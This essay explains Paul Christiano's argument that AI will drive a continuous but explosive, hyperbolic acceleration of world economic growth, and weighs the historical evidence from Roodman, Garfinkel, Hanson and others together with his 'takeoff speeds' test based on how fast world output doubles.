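# Paul Christiano on hyperbolic growth and gradual but explosive AI takeoff

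## What Christiano claims and what hyperbolic growth is

The world economy has tended to grow faster as it has grown larger. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) points out that world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that act as people intend), argues that growth will probably accelerate again and that AI will probably be the cause. He expects the acceleration to be continuous, with growth passing through the rates between today's few percent a year and a far higher rate. He also expects it to be explosive, taking years rather than generations.

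Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and then ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to the introduction to an interview by Filan (2021). By the time of that interview, he had moved to the Alignment Research Center, which works on aligning future machine-learning systems with human interests.

Christiano made the argument in pieces, on his personal blog, The Sideways View, and in discussions elsewhere. He probably posted *Hyperbolic growth* in October 2017. In *Takeoff speeds*, posted on 24 February 2018, he argued for a continuous acceleration spread across the economy rather than a breakthrough inside one small group. In 2020 he commented on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a sceptical essay on the historical evidence. In 2021 he defended his position in debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt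 change. One of these debates took place in writing on 14 September.

Christiano expects what he calls a "slow" takeoff, but the word can mislead. Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects on the world to AI that transforms it. In the fast takeoff he argues against, economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without spending time near 30%. In his slow takeoff, growth does spend time near 30% first, which is already about ten times the present rate. He also thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an increasing pace, is very likely. He disputes the assumption that weaker AI will have left the world mostly unchanged until then.

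### From exponential to hyperbolic growth

An economy that grows by 3% every year doubles about every 23 years, however large it has become. This is exponential growth, written as dx/dt = a·x, where x is the size of the economy, t is time and a is the growth rate. The yearly increase grows in proportion to the economy, so the percentage stays the same.

Hyperbolic growth takes one change to the equation:

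dx/dt = a·x^(1+α)

Dividing both sides by x gives a percentage growth rate of a·x^α. If the growth exponent α is zero, this rate doesn't depend on the economy's size, and growth is exponential. If α is above zero, a larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate. As the essay *Hyperbolic takeoff* explains, the constant a only sets the time scale, so measuring time in seconds instead of years reduces a without changing the shape of the curve.

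An economy growing from 2 to 4 is, at each stage, twice as large as it was at the matching stage of growing from 1 to 2. Its percentage growth rate is therefore 2^α times as high, and the doubling takes 2^(-α) times as long. Each later doubling time shrinks by the same factor. If the current doubling takes D years, then it and the infinitely many doublings after it take D/(1 − 2^(-α)) years in total. This total is finite, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

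With α = 1 the factor is one half. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) describes world population in the second millennium in just these terms, each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Suppose that 16 years remain before the infinite point, and set the size of the economy at that moment to 1:

| Years left | Size of economy | Growth rate at that moment | Time to next doubling |
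|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 6.25% a year | 8 years |
| 8 | 2 | 12.5% a year | 4 years |
| 4 | 4 | 25% a year | 2 years |
| 2 | 8 | 50% a year | 1 year |
| 1 | 16 | 100% a year | 6 months |

After eight years, an exponential economy that also starts with an eight-year doubling would be the same size as the hyperbolic economy in the table. Seven years later, the hyperbolic economy would be more than four times as large as the exponential one. Its growth is explosive but still continuous, because it passes through every rate on the way up. It also meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, since a four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling.

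The exponent α need not be 1. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy, which would put α near 1. Roodman's fitted curve for world output has a lower α of about 0.56. On that curve, output rises about 61-fold each time the years remaining fall by a factor of ten, and each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. The difference matters for dates, since an economy whose current doubling takes 20 years has 40 years left if α is 1 and about 62 if α is 0.56.

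Written this way, exponential growth looks like an unusual case, because it requires α to be exactly zero. If α is slightly above zero, the curve reaches infinity in finite time, and if it is slightly below, each doubling takes longer than the last. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) found the same problem throughout growth economics. Models meant to explain technological progress, instead of assuming it, typically yield steady growth only if some parameter takes one precise value. The economist Growiec proved in 2007 that this holds for a wide class of them.

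At least one model produces steady exponential growth without needing a parameter to have exactly the right value. In this 2020 model by the economist Peretto, new firms enter the market at just the rate that dilutes research spending and holds growth steady. Davidson counts the model as slight evidence for exponential growth but finds it hard to believe, partly because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population. Anyone who thinks growth is naturally hyperbolic still has to explain why income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by a steady 2% or so a year since about 1900.

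### Why the infinity is not literal

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a day they evidently chose as a joke. The curve stopped fitting long before then, because population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. Roodman's own curve, fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. He had hoped that adding random shocks to the model would make the explosion merely possible, but it remained almost certain. The economist Robert Solow once mocked such models for implying that a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

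No one in this debate expects infinite output. Roodman gives two reasons why a real economy must stop following the curve. First, inventions take time to adopt, whereas the equation treats innovation as an endless series of infinitely small steps that each spread around the world at once. With any adoption lag, growth proceeds in finite steps and output stays finite, though it may still become enormous. Second, the equation leaves out natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that sunlight replenishes and production uses up, his simulated economy took off a thousand years sooner, depleted the stock and collapsed.

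Neither correction brings back steady growth, and an economy can go through several very short doublings before it leaves the curve, well short of infinity. If some limit halts the economy in the table at sixteen times its starting size, it will already have gone through the doublings of eight, four, two and one years. Christiano's claim needs only a finite stretch like this. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is still a rough guide to when growth must change course if the trend continues until then. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, read such points as foreshadowing "an important transition or change of regime". Roodman himself stops short of forecasting an explosion. He takes the curve as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and thinks output might spike, plunge or do some of each.

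### Two routes to acceleration

A curve's fit to past data is weak evidence about the future unless a mechanism explains the fit, and Christiano gives two that would explain it.

The first begins with physical expansion. Suppose a civilisation has unused energy around it, such as sunlight falling on empty land, and its technology never improves. It can spend the energy it captures on building more of whatever captures energy. Each unit copies itself at a fixed pace, so growth is exponential. If technology instead improves as the civilisation expands, because a larger civilisation does more research, copying gets faster with size and α rises above zero. How far it rises depends on how fast the returns to technology diminish, but a modest effect is enough to make growth hyperbolic. If each doubling in size makes copying only 10% faster, α is about 0.14, and the current doubling and all later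 ones together take eleven times as long as the current one alone.

In the second mechanism, land, energy and machines stay fixed, and all growth comes from better technology. Suppose that doubling the level of technology doubles output, and that a constant share of output goes into research. After one doubling, the economy spends twice as much on research. If the next doubling of technology takes less than twice the research effort, it arrives sooner than the last one, and growth is hyperbolic. If it takes exactly twice the effort, growth is exponential, and if it takes more, growth slows down. So growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided they don't get harder too quickly. Christiano thinks that past technologies met the condition for hyperbolic growth, at least if a doubling of food counts as a doubling of output, and that modern information technology meets it too.

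Christiano would call hyperbolic growth a plausible guess even without any historical data. Because growth has accelerated enormously, he calls it a solid best guess. He would bet on further dramatic acceleration even if the historical record turned out not to follow this exact equation. AI could contribute to this acceleration by either route. Machines that build and run other machines could turn output back into captured energy without needing more workers, or AI could bring technology in general up to the pace of progress in computer hardware and software.

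### People, ideas and output

Christiano expects AI to play the role in growth that people played for most of history. More people came up with more ideas, better ideas raised output, which was mostly food, and more food fed more people. This loop speeds up because ideas are what economists call non-rival, meaning that any number of farmers can use the same plough design at once, even though each needs their own plough.

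Roodman shows the effect with a toy economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. One more generation takes each input to 42 and output to 1,764. Output has multiplied by 4, then by 9, then by 49. If technology stays at its starting level, the same economy only doubles every generation.

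There is some evidence that the loop operated. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Davidson reports that by 1500 the regions' ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. But five cases are few, and the regions also differed in other ways. Eurasia, for instance, seems to have begun with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. Garfinkel suspects that models of this type overstate how much innovation contributed to premodern growth.

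From about 1880 the loop weakened. People in developed countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer (the demographic transition), so higher output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Capital and technology still reinforced each other, but on Davidson's account the returns to those two alone were too weak to keep growth accelerating. Growth held steady because the number of researchers kept rising exponentially, which roughly made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson is about 75% confident that population growth is the ultimate cause of the recent steady growth. If he is right, then without advanced AI, income growth should slow over this century as population growth slows.

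AI could take the place of the missing people. If AI systems can substitute very effectively for human workers, in research as well as production, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and so more output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists this return of the old loop as one of three forces that could speed up growth about tenfold. The other two are the rapid expansion of an AI workforce and the large gain in output from automating a lot of work quickly.

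The argument depends heavily on the condition about substitution. A few tasks that AI cannot do might hold back all the rest. Returns to research might also diminish too steeply for the loop to accelerate. Davidson considers these and other objections and concludes that growth above 30% a year is plausible by 2100 but far from certain. If the loop does return, it may do so gradually. *Hyperbolic takeoff* allows for a period between the two regimes in which AI systems become able to do more and more of the tasks that people do. The length of that period and the value of α are separate unknowns.

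## How Christiano reads the record of economic growth

Christiano measures history in doublings of output because he expects growth to accelerate sooner when the economy is already growing faster. An economy that doubles every thousand years may take millennia to accelerate noticeably, while one that doubles every 20 years could do so within decades. The table uses figures from Roodman's post for Open Philanthropy, in 1990 dollars. The doubling times are averages over each period.

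| Period | World output, start to end | Doublings | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1820 | $1.6 billion to $741 billion | 8.9 | about 1,300 years |
| 1820 to 2000 | $741 billion to about $37 trillion | 5.6 | about 32 years |
| 2000 to 2019 | about $37 trillion to $73.6 trillion | 1 | 19 years |

AI Impacts plots doubling time against the size of the world economy, using estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong. The graph gives every doubling the same width, however many years it took. Growth rates in DeLong's series range over five orders of magnitude. AI Impacts estimates that when the economy doubles, the absolute amount it adds each year rises by a factor of 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, or about 2.8 to 3.4. Under exponential growth, the factor would be exactly 2. The percentage growth rate therefore rises by 41% to 68% with each doubling, which puts α between 0.5 and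 0.75. AI Impacts' looser summary implies a somewhat higher α, near 1.

The same fit gives a date for the infinite point from the growth in any period. Growth in the first five centuries CE gives a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 gives about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gives the late 20th century. These dates are close together for projections made from such distant periods.

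Nobody measured ancient output, so DeLong multiplied population estimates by crude guesses at income per person. Roodman's first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Output figures from before about 1800 therefore mostly reflect population estimates. The AI Impacts graph also leaves out brief periods of decline, which makes past growth look smoother than it was.

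### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman asked whether chance could explain history's departures from a smooth curve. In his model the growth rate still tends to rise with output, but random shocks push output up or down at every moment, and each shock affects all later growth. A plague that shrinks the economy, for example, also delays its next acceleration. Roodman fitted the model to his whole series, which gave an α of about 0.55, then ran it forward thousands of times from 10,000 BCE.

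In one simulated history, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. The median date of the explosion is 1527. Actual history stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit. Roodman's date of 2047 for output becoming infinite is the median when the simulations start from actual output in 2019.

Roodman then ran a harder test. For each of 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, he fitted the model only to earlier data and calculated the actual figure's percentile among the simulated ones. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all at low percentiles. He concludes that 19th-century growth departed from the earlier pattern and that recent growth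 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

Christiano sees a related flaw in the model, which treats the luck of each doubling as independent of the last. In reality, one stagnant doubling makes another more likely, so the true range of possible dates is wider than the model's. Neither he nor Roodman trusts the model's near-certain prediction of an explosion.

### Garfinkel's case for a single jump

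Much of the population data before 1500 is guesswork. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled a widely used atlas of historical population, joked that they had only occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Garfinkel also finds that the figures, taken at face value, give little support to a long hyperbolic trend. He fitted an equation in which the population growth rate depends on population raised to an exponent, which plays the same role as α. Starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one data point at a time, he found that the exponent was not clearly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the plausible range was about -0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for steady exponential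 growth. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent was above zero for most of the period, but that result depended mainly on a single data point covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began.

Including the modern era produces a positive exponent, but a single jump in the growth rate would also produce one. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. Fitting the equation to that world's data would give an exponent clearly above zero, even though its growth rate changed only once. A good fit to all of history is therefore not enough to distinguish a long acceleration from a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution.

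He looked for better evidence in archaeology. Researchers estimate regional populations by counting remains and charcoal dated to each period. Most of their graphs show short, large bursts of growth, often followed by flat or falling population. The researchers tend to link the bursts to the start of intensive farming. Growth over the millennia containing these bursts was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500, which weakens the idea that growth sped up between the two periods.

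Garfinkel's other reasons come from economic history. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, when China had perhaps 30 times as many people and similarly advanced technology but was making little technical progress. If larger populations produce faster innovation, Britain is an odd place for the acceleration to start. Modern countries also show that barriers other than population size can hold growth down. For much of its history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, largely because of different institutions. Before the Industrial Revolution, every country faced at least one such barrier, since nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals.

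Garfinkel doesn't claim to have shown that a jump happened. He thinks the data leave everyone largely ignorant about growth before modern times.

### Hanson's series of exponentials

The neatest rival to the hyperbola treats history as a few long periods of steady growth. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted such a model to DeLong's series, replacing the oldest population figures with newer ones that reach back two million years. His preferred version has three growth modes:

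| Growth mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In Hanson's model, each mode of growth can replace the last either sharply or gradually. Farming took over sharply, as expected if it competed with hunting for the same land and labour. Industry has taken over slowly, because better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better farm tools. Because of this slow transition, the whole economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, even though the industrial mode has a much shorter doubling time. His model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

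Growth could also speed up sharply if economic history consists of separate modes. Each of Hanson's transitions shortened the doubling time by a factor of more than 100. If another transition does the same, the economy would double every one to three weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects such a transition within a century or so and thinks it would take less than five years. He also calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

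### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied to Garfinkel at length in the comments on the essay. He first conceded that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. They had mattered as evidence that growth had sped up. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, which is far too much. But if the estimate for AD 1 is wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is believable without any acceleration.

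Losing this period removes one data point in favour of continuous acceleration. Christiano argues that it also removes one against continuous acceleration, because growth over those 1,500 years was slower than a hyperbolic model predicts. Acceleration is still clear over much longer periods and since 1500.

He then argues that a model of three successive exponentials should start with a lower probability than a hyperbola. Such a model has to specify how fast each exponential grew and when the next one replaced it. Before looking at the data, one must spread probability over all the possible rates and dates, so any particular version gets only a small share. Extra parameters also help a model fit data even when it is wrong. Hanson's preferred model has eight parameters, while a simple hyperbola has two or three, so his smaller error is weaker evidence for his model.

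Christiano suspects that people take the jumps seriously mainly because they already think of the farming and industrial revolutions as separate events. That impression rests on the kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects elsewhere. Garfinkel called this a fair point but kept some confidence in the historians, who draw on much more than estimates of world output. Foraging, farming and industrial societies seem so different to him that he would be surprised if one simple equation described them all. If growth was not hyperbolic, he thinks three neat exponentials are less likely than growth that followed no clean pattern within each era but stayed below some rough ceiling.

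The data after 1500 are the most reliable, and Christiano says three exponentials fit them terribly, because the growth rate kept rising for centuries instead of moving from one steady rate to another. Britain had a similar pattern after industrialisation began. According to Our World in Data, British income per person grew 0.4% a year from 1800 to 1850, 1% from 1850 to 1900, 0.8% from 1900 to 1950 and 2.4% from 1950 to 2000. The wars of the early 20th century probably lowered the 1900 to 1950 rate, and recovery from them may have raised the next one.

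Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years could easily look like this. New methods spread unevenly around the world, so the total need not resemble two exponentials added together. Potatoes, maize and other American crops also gave growth after 1500 an unusual boost by letting farmers in Europe and Asia use land too poor for wheat or rice. This weakens Christiano's best evidence considerably, because a slow one-off transition would also produce the gradual rise in world growth from 1500 to 1950 that he predicts.

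Christiano thinks that noisy but continuous growth would also produce the bursts seen in the archaeological record. When he fitted curves to histories simulated with several random growth models, two unrelated exponentials joined together often matched a single history well, even though the underlying process had no jumps. He also noticed that the supposed turning points in the archaeological studies came at different times and that no common event explained them. Garfinkel shared some of these doubts, and thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the archaeological data was useless for this question.

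Christiano allows for one kind of real jump in growth. If foragers' food supply is roughly constant while a small farming population grows steadily, farming barely affects the total at first. Once farmers produce a large share of the food, the whole economy's growth rate rises to match theirs. He thinks this may have happened with agriculture, and that an automated sector could do something similar. If that sector doubled every year or two, it would add about 5 percentage points to world growth by the time it made up 10% of the economy.

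Even a jump of this kind takes time. If the two sectors add together, the new one has to double a little over six times, relative to the old one, to go from 10% of the total to 90%. At Hanson's rate for farming, that would take more than 5,000 years.

### Causes, chance and the value of α

The two also disagreed about what could have caused a jump around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel listed seven ways in which earlier economies differed from modern ones, including their energy sources, education, laws and attitudes to progress. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden change harder to explain, because all seven would have to shift together. If they changed at different times, growth would speed up gradually. Garfinkel answered that historians generally believe they did change within the same few centuries, and that some of the changes caused others. The economist Robert Allen,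 for example, argues that expanding trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour.

Christiano noted that China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, which might mean the country was close to its own industrial revolution. Garfinkel attributed the growth mainly to new crops and wider markets, and cited estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840. Christiano agreed that the surge looked like a blip, but he still thought China had a good chance of rapid innovation within another 500 years. He counts a delay of that length as ordinary noise at this scale. Because he allows for delays this long, his view is compatible with the historians' detailed accounts, but very little in the premodern record could count against it.

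Roodman, who mostly sided with Christiano, objected that Garfinkel had often tested the wrong value of α. Kremer had claimed that the growth rate rises in proportion to population, which means α = 1. Evidence against α = 1 doesn't rule out a value between 0 and 1, which would still mean hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel agreed that the important question is whether α is above 0. His range of -0.2 to 0.5 for the data before 1700 does little to answer that question, because it includes steady exponential growth (α = 0) and its upper end is just below Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

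Roodman also complained that no simple theory generates a series of exponentials. Taken literally, Hanson's equation implies that a tiny industrial sector was already growing two million years ago and only recently became large enough to notice. Still, Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, partly because 19th-century growth differed so much from his own model's predictions.

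A more recent study, Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), finds some acceleration before the Industrial Revolution as well as a break around it. Yakovenko fitted curves to world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years, and then sped up gradually. Around 1693 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and from then until 2000 the population followed a hyperbola with α = 1.

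The early acceleration favours Christiano and the break favours Garfinkel, but neither is strong evidence. The figures before 1800 come from a database of historical estimates and have the weaknesses that Garfinkel described. Yakovenko attributes the break to industry and fossil fuels, whereas Garfinkel points out that coal mattered little to world growth before the 19th century.

### The slowdown since 1960

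World growth stopped accelerating around 1960 and then slowed. This is the best evidence against the trend, and it comes from the period with the best data. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay on this change, plots doubling times that fall towards zero along a nearly straight line for most of history and then depart from that line.

Magnus Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, argues that an explosion is not the most likely future, and he has since suggested that growth rates may already have peaked for good. Using Christiano's own measure, he points out that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while annual growth has fallen from about 6% to about 3%. Since 1955 it has doubled four times, with a similar fall in growth. Vinding says that in earlier history three doublings had almost always brought faster growth. A later essay,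 *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, puts the underlying growth rate in 2021 at 2.65%.

Growth fell far short of the trend. With α at 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, from 6% to almost 19% a year. Vinding's comparison starts in an exceptionally fast period, which exaggerates the fall, but a more typical starting rate of 4% would still have led to more than 12%. The slowdown is also harder to dismiss when measured in doublings, because three doublings are about a fifth of the total in Roodman's series, even though sixty years is a tiny part of its 12,000 years.

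Hanson's model does badly here too. In the model, industry overtakes the older part of the economy in 2020, when world output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years, but the last doubling before then took 19 years.

Christiano accepts that decades of stagnation should raise the probability of more stagnation, but he still thinks renewed acceleration is the best single guess. Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he doesn't know whether this one will.

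A better reply explains the slowdown. Davidson argues that the demographic transition broke the loop in which more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output again. If he is right, the theory behind hyperbolic growth predicts that growth should have stopped accelerating. The timing of the slowdown roughly fits the 1968 peak in population growth. AI Impacts makes a similar point about falling birth rates.

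If this reply is right, the mechanism still holds, but the old curve can't simply be extrapolated. Because the curve depended on a growing population, it can no longer be used to predict when growth will next accelerate, and the forecast depends on AI doing what additional people once did. Vinding doubts that this would be enough. He sees human thinking as one bottleneck among many, alongside manufacturing and energy, and expects growth to continue roughly along its recent path even if machines surpass people at most mental tasks.

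### What the record can support

Despite the problems with the data, the record is strong evidence that growth has sped up enormously, but much weaker evidence that it did so smoothly. Output took over a thousand years to double, on average, before 1820 and has taken about 30 years since. An error of a factor of two in an ancient population estimate changes the number of doublings by only one, which is too little to remove that difference. The same error could easily hide an acceleration between AD 1 and 1500 or create a false one.

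Both readings leave open the possibility that growth will accelerate again. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that separate growth modes would still leave a good chance of explosive growth this century, though the case would be somewhat weaker. Garfinkel thinks that someone who was sure growth had jumped twice, and knew nothing else, should probably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. Christiano concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from the historical trend. He considers this an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, and looks to the technology itself for a more definite answer.

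## Defining a slow takeoff by how fast world output doubles

Christiano wanted to state his view of AI as a prediction that people who disagreed with him could check. In *Takeoff speeds* he predicted that "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" would come before "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Takeoff is slow if the prediction holds, and fast if output doubles in one year without a complete four-year doubling first.

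World output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate, while output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. The companion prediction is that output will double over eight years, growing about 9% a year, before it doubles over two years, growing about 41% a year.

"Complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise any steadily growing economy would qualify, because output would at least double over a four-year period containing the one-year doubling.

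### Why a slower takeoff means an earlier impact

Christiano thinks a slower takeoff means AI changes the world sooner. Suppose AI that can double world output in a year arrives on the same date whether takeoff is slow or fast. In a fast takeoff, growth stays near today's rate until shortly before that date, whereas in a slow takeoff, weaker AI raises growth for years beforehand, so AI has changed the world more at every earlier date. In 2018 Christiano suggested that AI might bring growth of 50% a year some years before it brings growth of 100% a year.

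The speed of takeoff affects planning. In a slow takeoff, people would see well in advance that AI was going to transform the world. Researchers could test different approaches to safety on real systems, and policy-makers would have some time to respond, though they would all be working in a world already changing very fast. In a fast takeoff, people would make the crucial decisions in a world much like that of 2018, except that one group would be about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Christiano warns that even a slow takeoff would last only a few years, so people could still fail if they hadn't prepared.

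In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. He is right that the date of superintelligence isn't fixed. Christiano's "sooner" only compares two paths that reach superintelligence on the same date, so it doesn't predict whether AI will transform the economy in 2030 or 2050.

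### The test on a hyperbolic curve

On a smooth hyperbolic path, each doubling takes 2^(-α) times as long as the one before, so n doublings multiply the doubling time by 2^(-αn). To go from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling, the doubling time has to fall to a quarter:

2^(-αn) = 1/4, which gives n = 2/α

Output therefore doubles 2/α times between the start of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling. The four-year doubling is complete by the time the one-year doubling starts if 2/α is at least 1, so α must be 2 or less. If α is exactly 2, the one-year doubling starts just as the four-year doubling ends. The limit is the same for the eight-year and two-year version, because the first doubling again takes four times as long as the second.

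| α | Doublings between the two starting points | Growth in the four years before the one-year doubling | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.6 | 4.4-fold | slow |
| 1 | 2 | 3-fold | slow |
| 2 | 1 | 2-fold | slow, on the boundary |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.65-fold | fast |

Historical estimates of α run from about 0.5 to about 1, well within the range that produces a slow takeoff. If AI returns the economy to its historical growth curve, takeoff should therefore be slow. A fast takeoff would require either a much higher α or a break in the curve, such as another of Hanson's jumps between growth modes. For example, a new sector that doubled every two weeks could grow from a tenth of the economy to nine-tenths in about three months.

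### Precedents for a fast takeoff

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same ratio to the past. Using estimates of world output drawn mostly from DeLong, it looks for times when output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many years before. It finds two:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
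- Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. Records from before then are sparse, but at the pace they suggest, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

The second case includes the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution doesn't appear on the list, so by this measure it was a slow takeoff. The doubling in the 300 years after 1300 nearly makes the list, because output hadn't doubled in the previous 1,200 years, but output had doubled at that pace before that. These cases depend on the same guesses about ancient population that weaken the rest of the early record.

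Christiano had believed his threshold was more abrupt than anything in history. When a commenter pointed him to these findings, he accepted that he had been wrong, although he suspected better data would make both accelerations look less abrupt. He then compared a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. He put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30%, and that of the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky imagines at 10% to 20%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* likewise reports that Christiano saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

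### The argument of "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano's main argument for expecting a slow takeoff has three premises:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will already be worth a great deal, and will speed up growth almost as much.
3. People will see this value coming and invest heavily to get it.

If all three premises hold at each level of ability, AI of intermediate power will produce intermediate growth first. For the argument to work, these stages must also last long enough for the economy to double in between. If a slightly worse version came only a week earlier, the first premise would hold but takeoff would not be slow.

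One objection is that powerful AI may depend on a missing key insight, so that AI would be of little use before the discovery and enormously powerful after it. Christiano defends his first premise by replying that technologies seldom develop this way, and that earlier AI applications depended relatively little on single insights. He gives a similar answer to the idea that AI will leap ahead once it becomes general enough to learn anything. If generality is so useful, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, while those systems are still weak in other ways.

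AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found 88 substantial breaks in technological trends, 39 of them large, but only ten events that produced a robust large break in at least one measure. Its researchers mostly examined cases that already looked abrupt, so such breaks are probably rarer in technology as a whole. Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule, and he considers the gap between chimps and humans the best argument against his view.

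One objection to the second premise is that weaker AI systems might have little effect on output before a very powerful one arrives. Companies take years to adopt today's AI, while a very powerful AI might spread itself quickly. Christiano, however, expects systems in between to take an intermediate time to deploy.

That reply is incomplete, because deployment also has to be fast compared with AI progress. If a new system takes three years to spread and a far better one appears after two, the economy never gets the full benefit of the older system. *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from human-range to superhuman ability, and predicts that AI will probably become superhuman before human-range AI has finished spreading. Yudkowsky adds that regulation would slow adoption further.

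Another objection to the first premise is that an AI that can improve itself might go from modest to overwhelming ability so quickly that the weaker versions hardly matter. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so weaker versions will speed up progress by smaller amounts first. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small, continuous change in the input can completely change the result. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, but if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows without limit.

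The counterexample shows that mediocre self-improvement could come only days before great self-improvement. Whether it will depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and on how much of the work has to wait for new computers and experiments. *Lossy self-improvement* takes a position close to Christiano's, arguing that AI self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

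The third premise is the least disputed. Christiano expects people to see powerful AI coming, and Yudkowsky also expects a deliberate project to build it, though some people had suggested it might emerge as a side effect of other work before anyone had invested seriously in it. They disagree about whether a weaker but profitable version will come first. Christiano argues that if a project can raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone would have had reason to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform it, because they would have made enormous profits in those six months. This step relies on the first two premises, since half the money has to buy something nearly as useful.

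### How the test works in a two-sector economy

AI could also improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI may have little effect on the total economy until AI is almost able to transform it. Christiano answered with a model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output.

Suppose that human output is constant at 1 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output reaches 1, because the total then goes from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 3 = 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.012. The total has therefore grown 1.98-fold in four years, just short of doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast. Small changes to the assumptions alter the result:

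| AI output each year | Human output each year | AI output when the one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth of the total in the four years before | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| triples | constant | 1.00 | 1.98-fold | fast, just barely |
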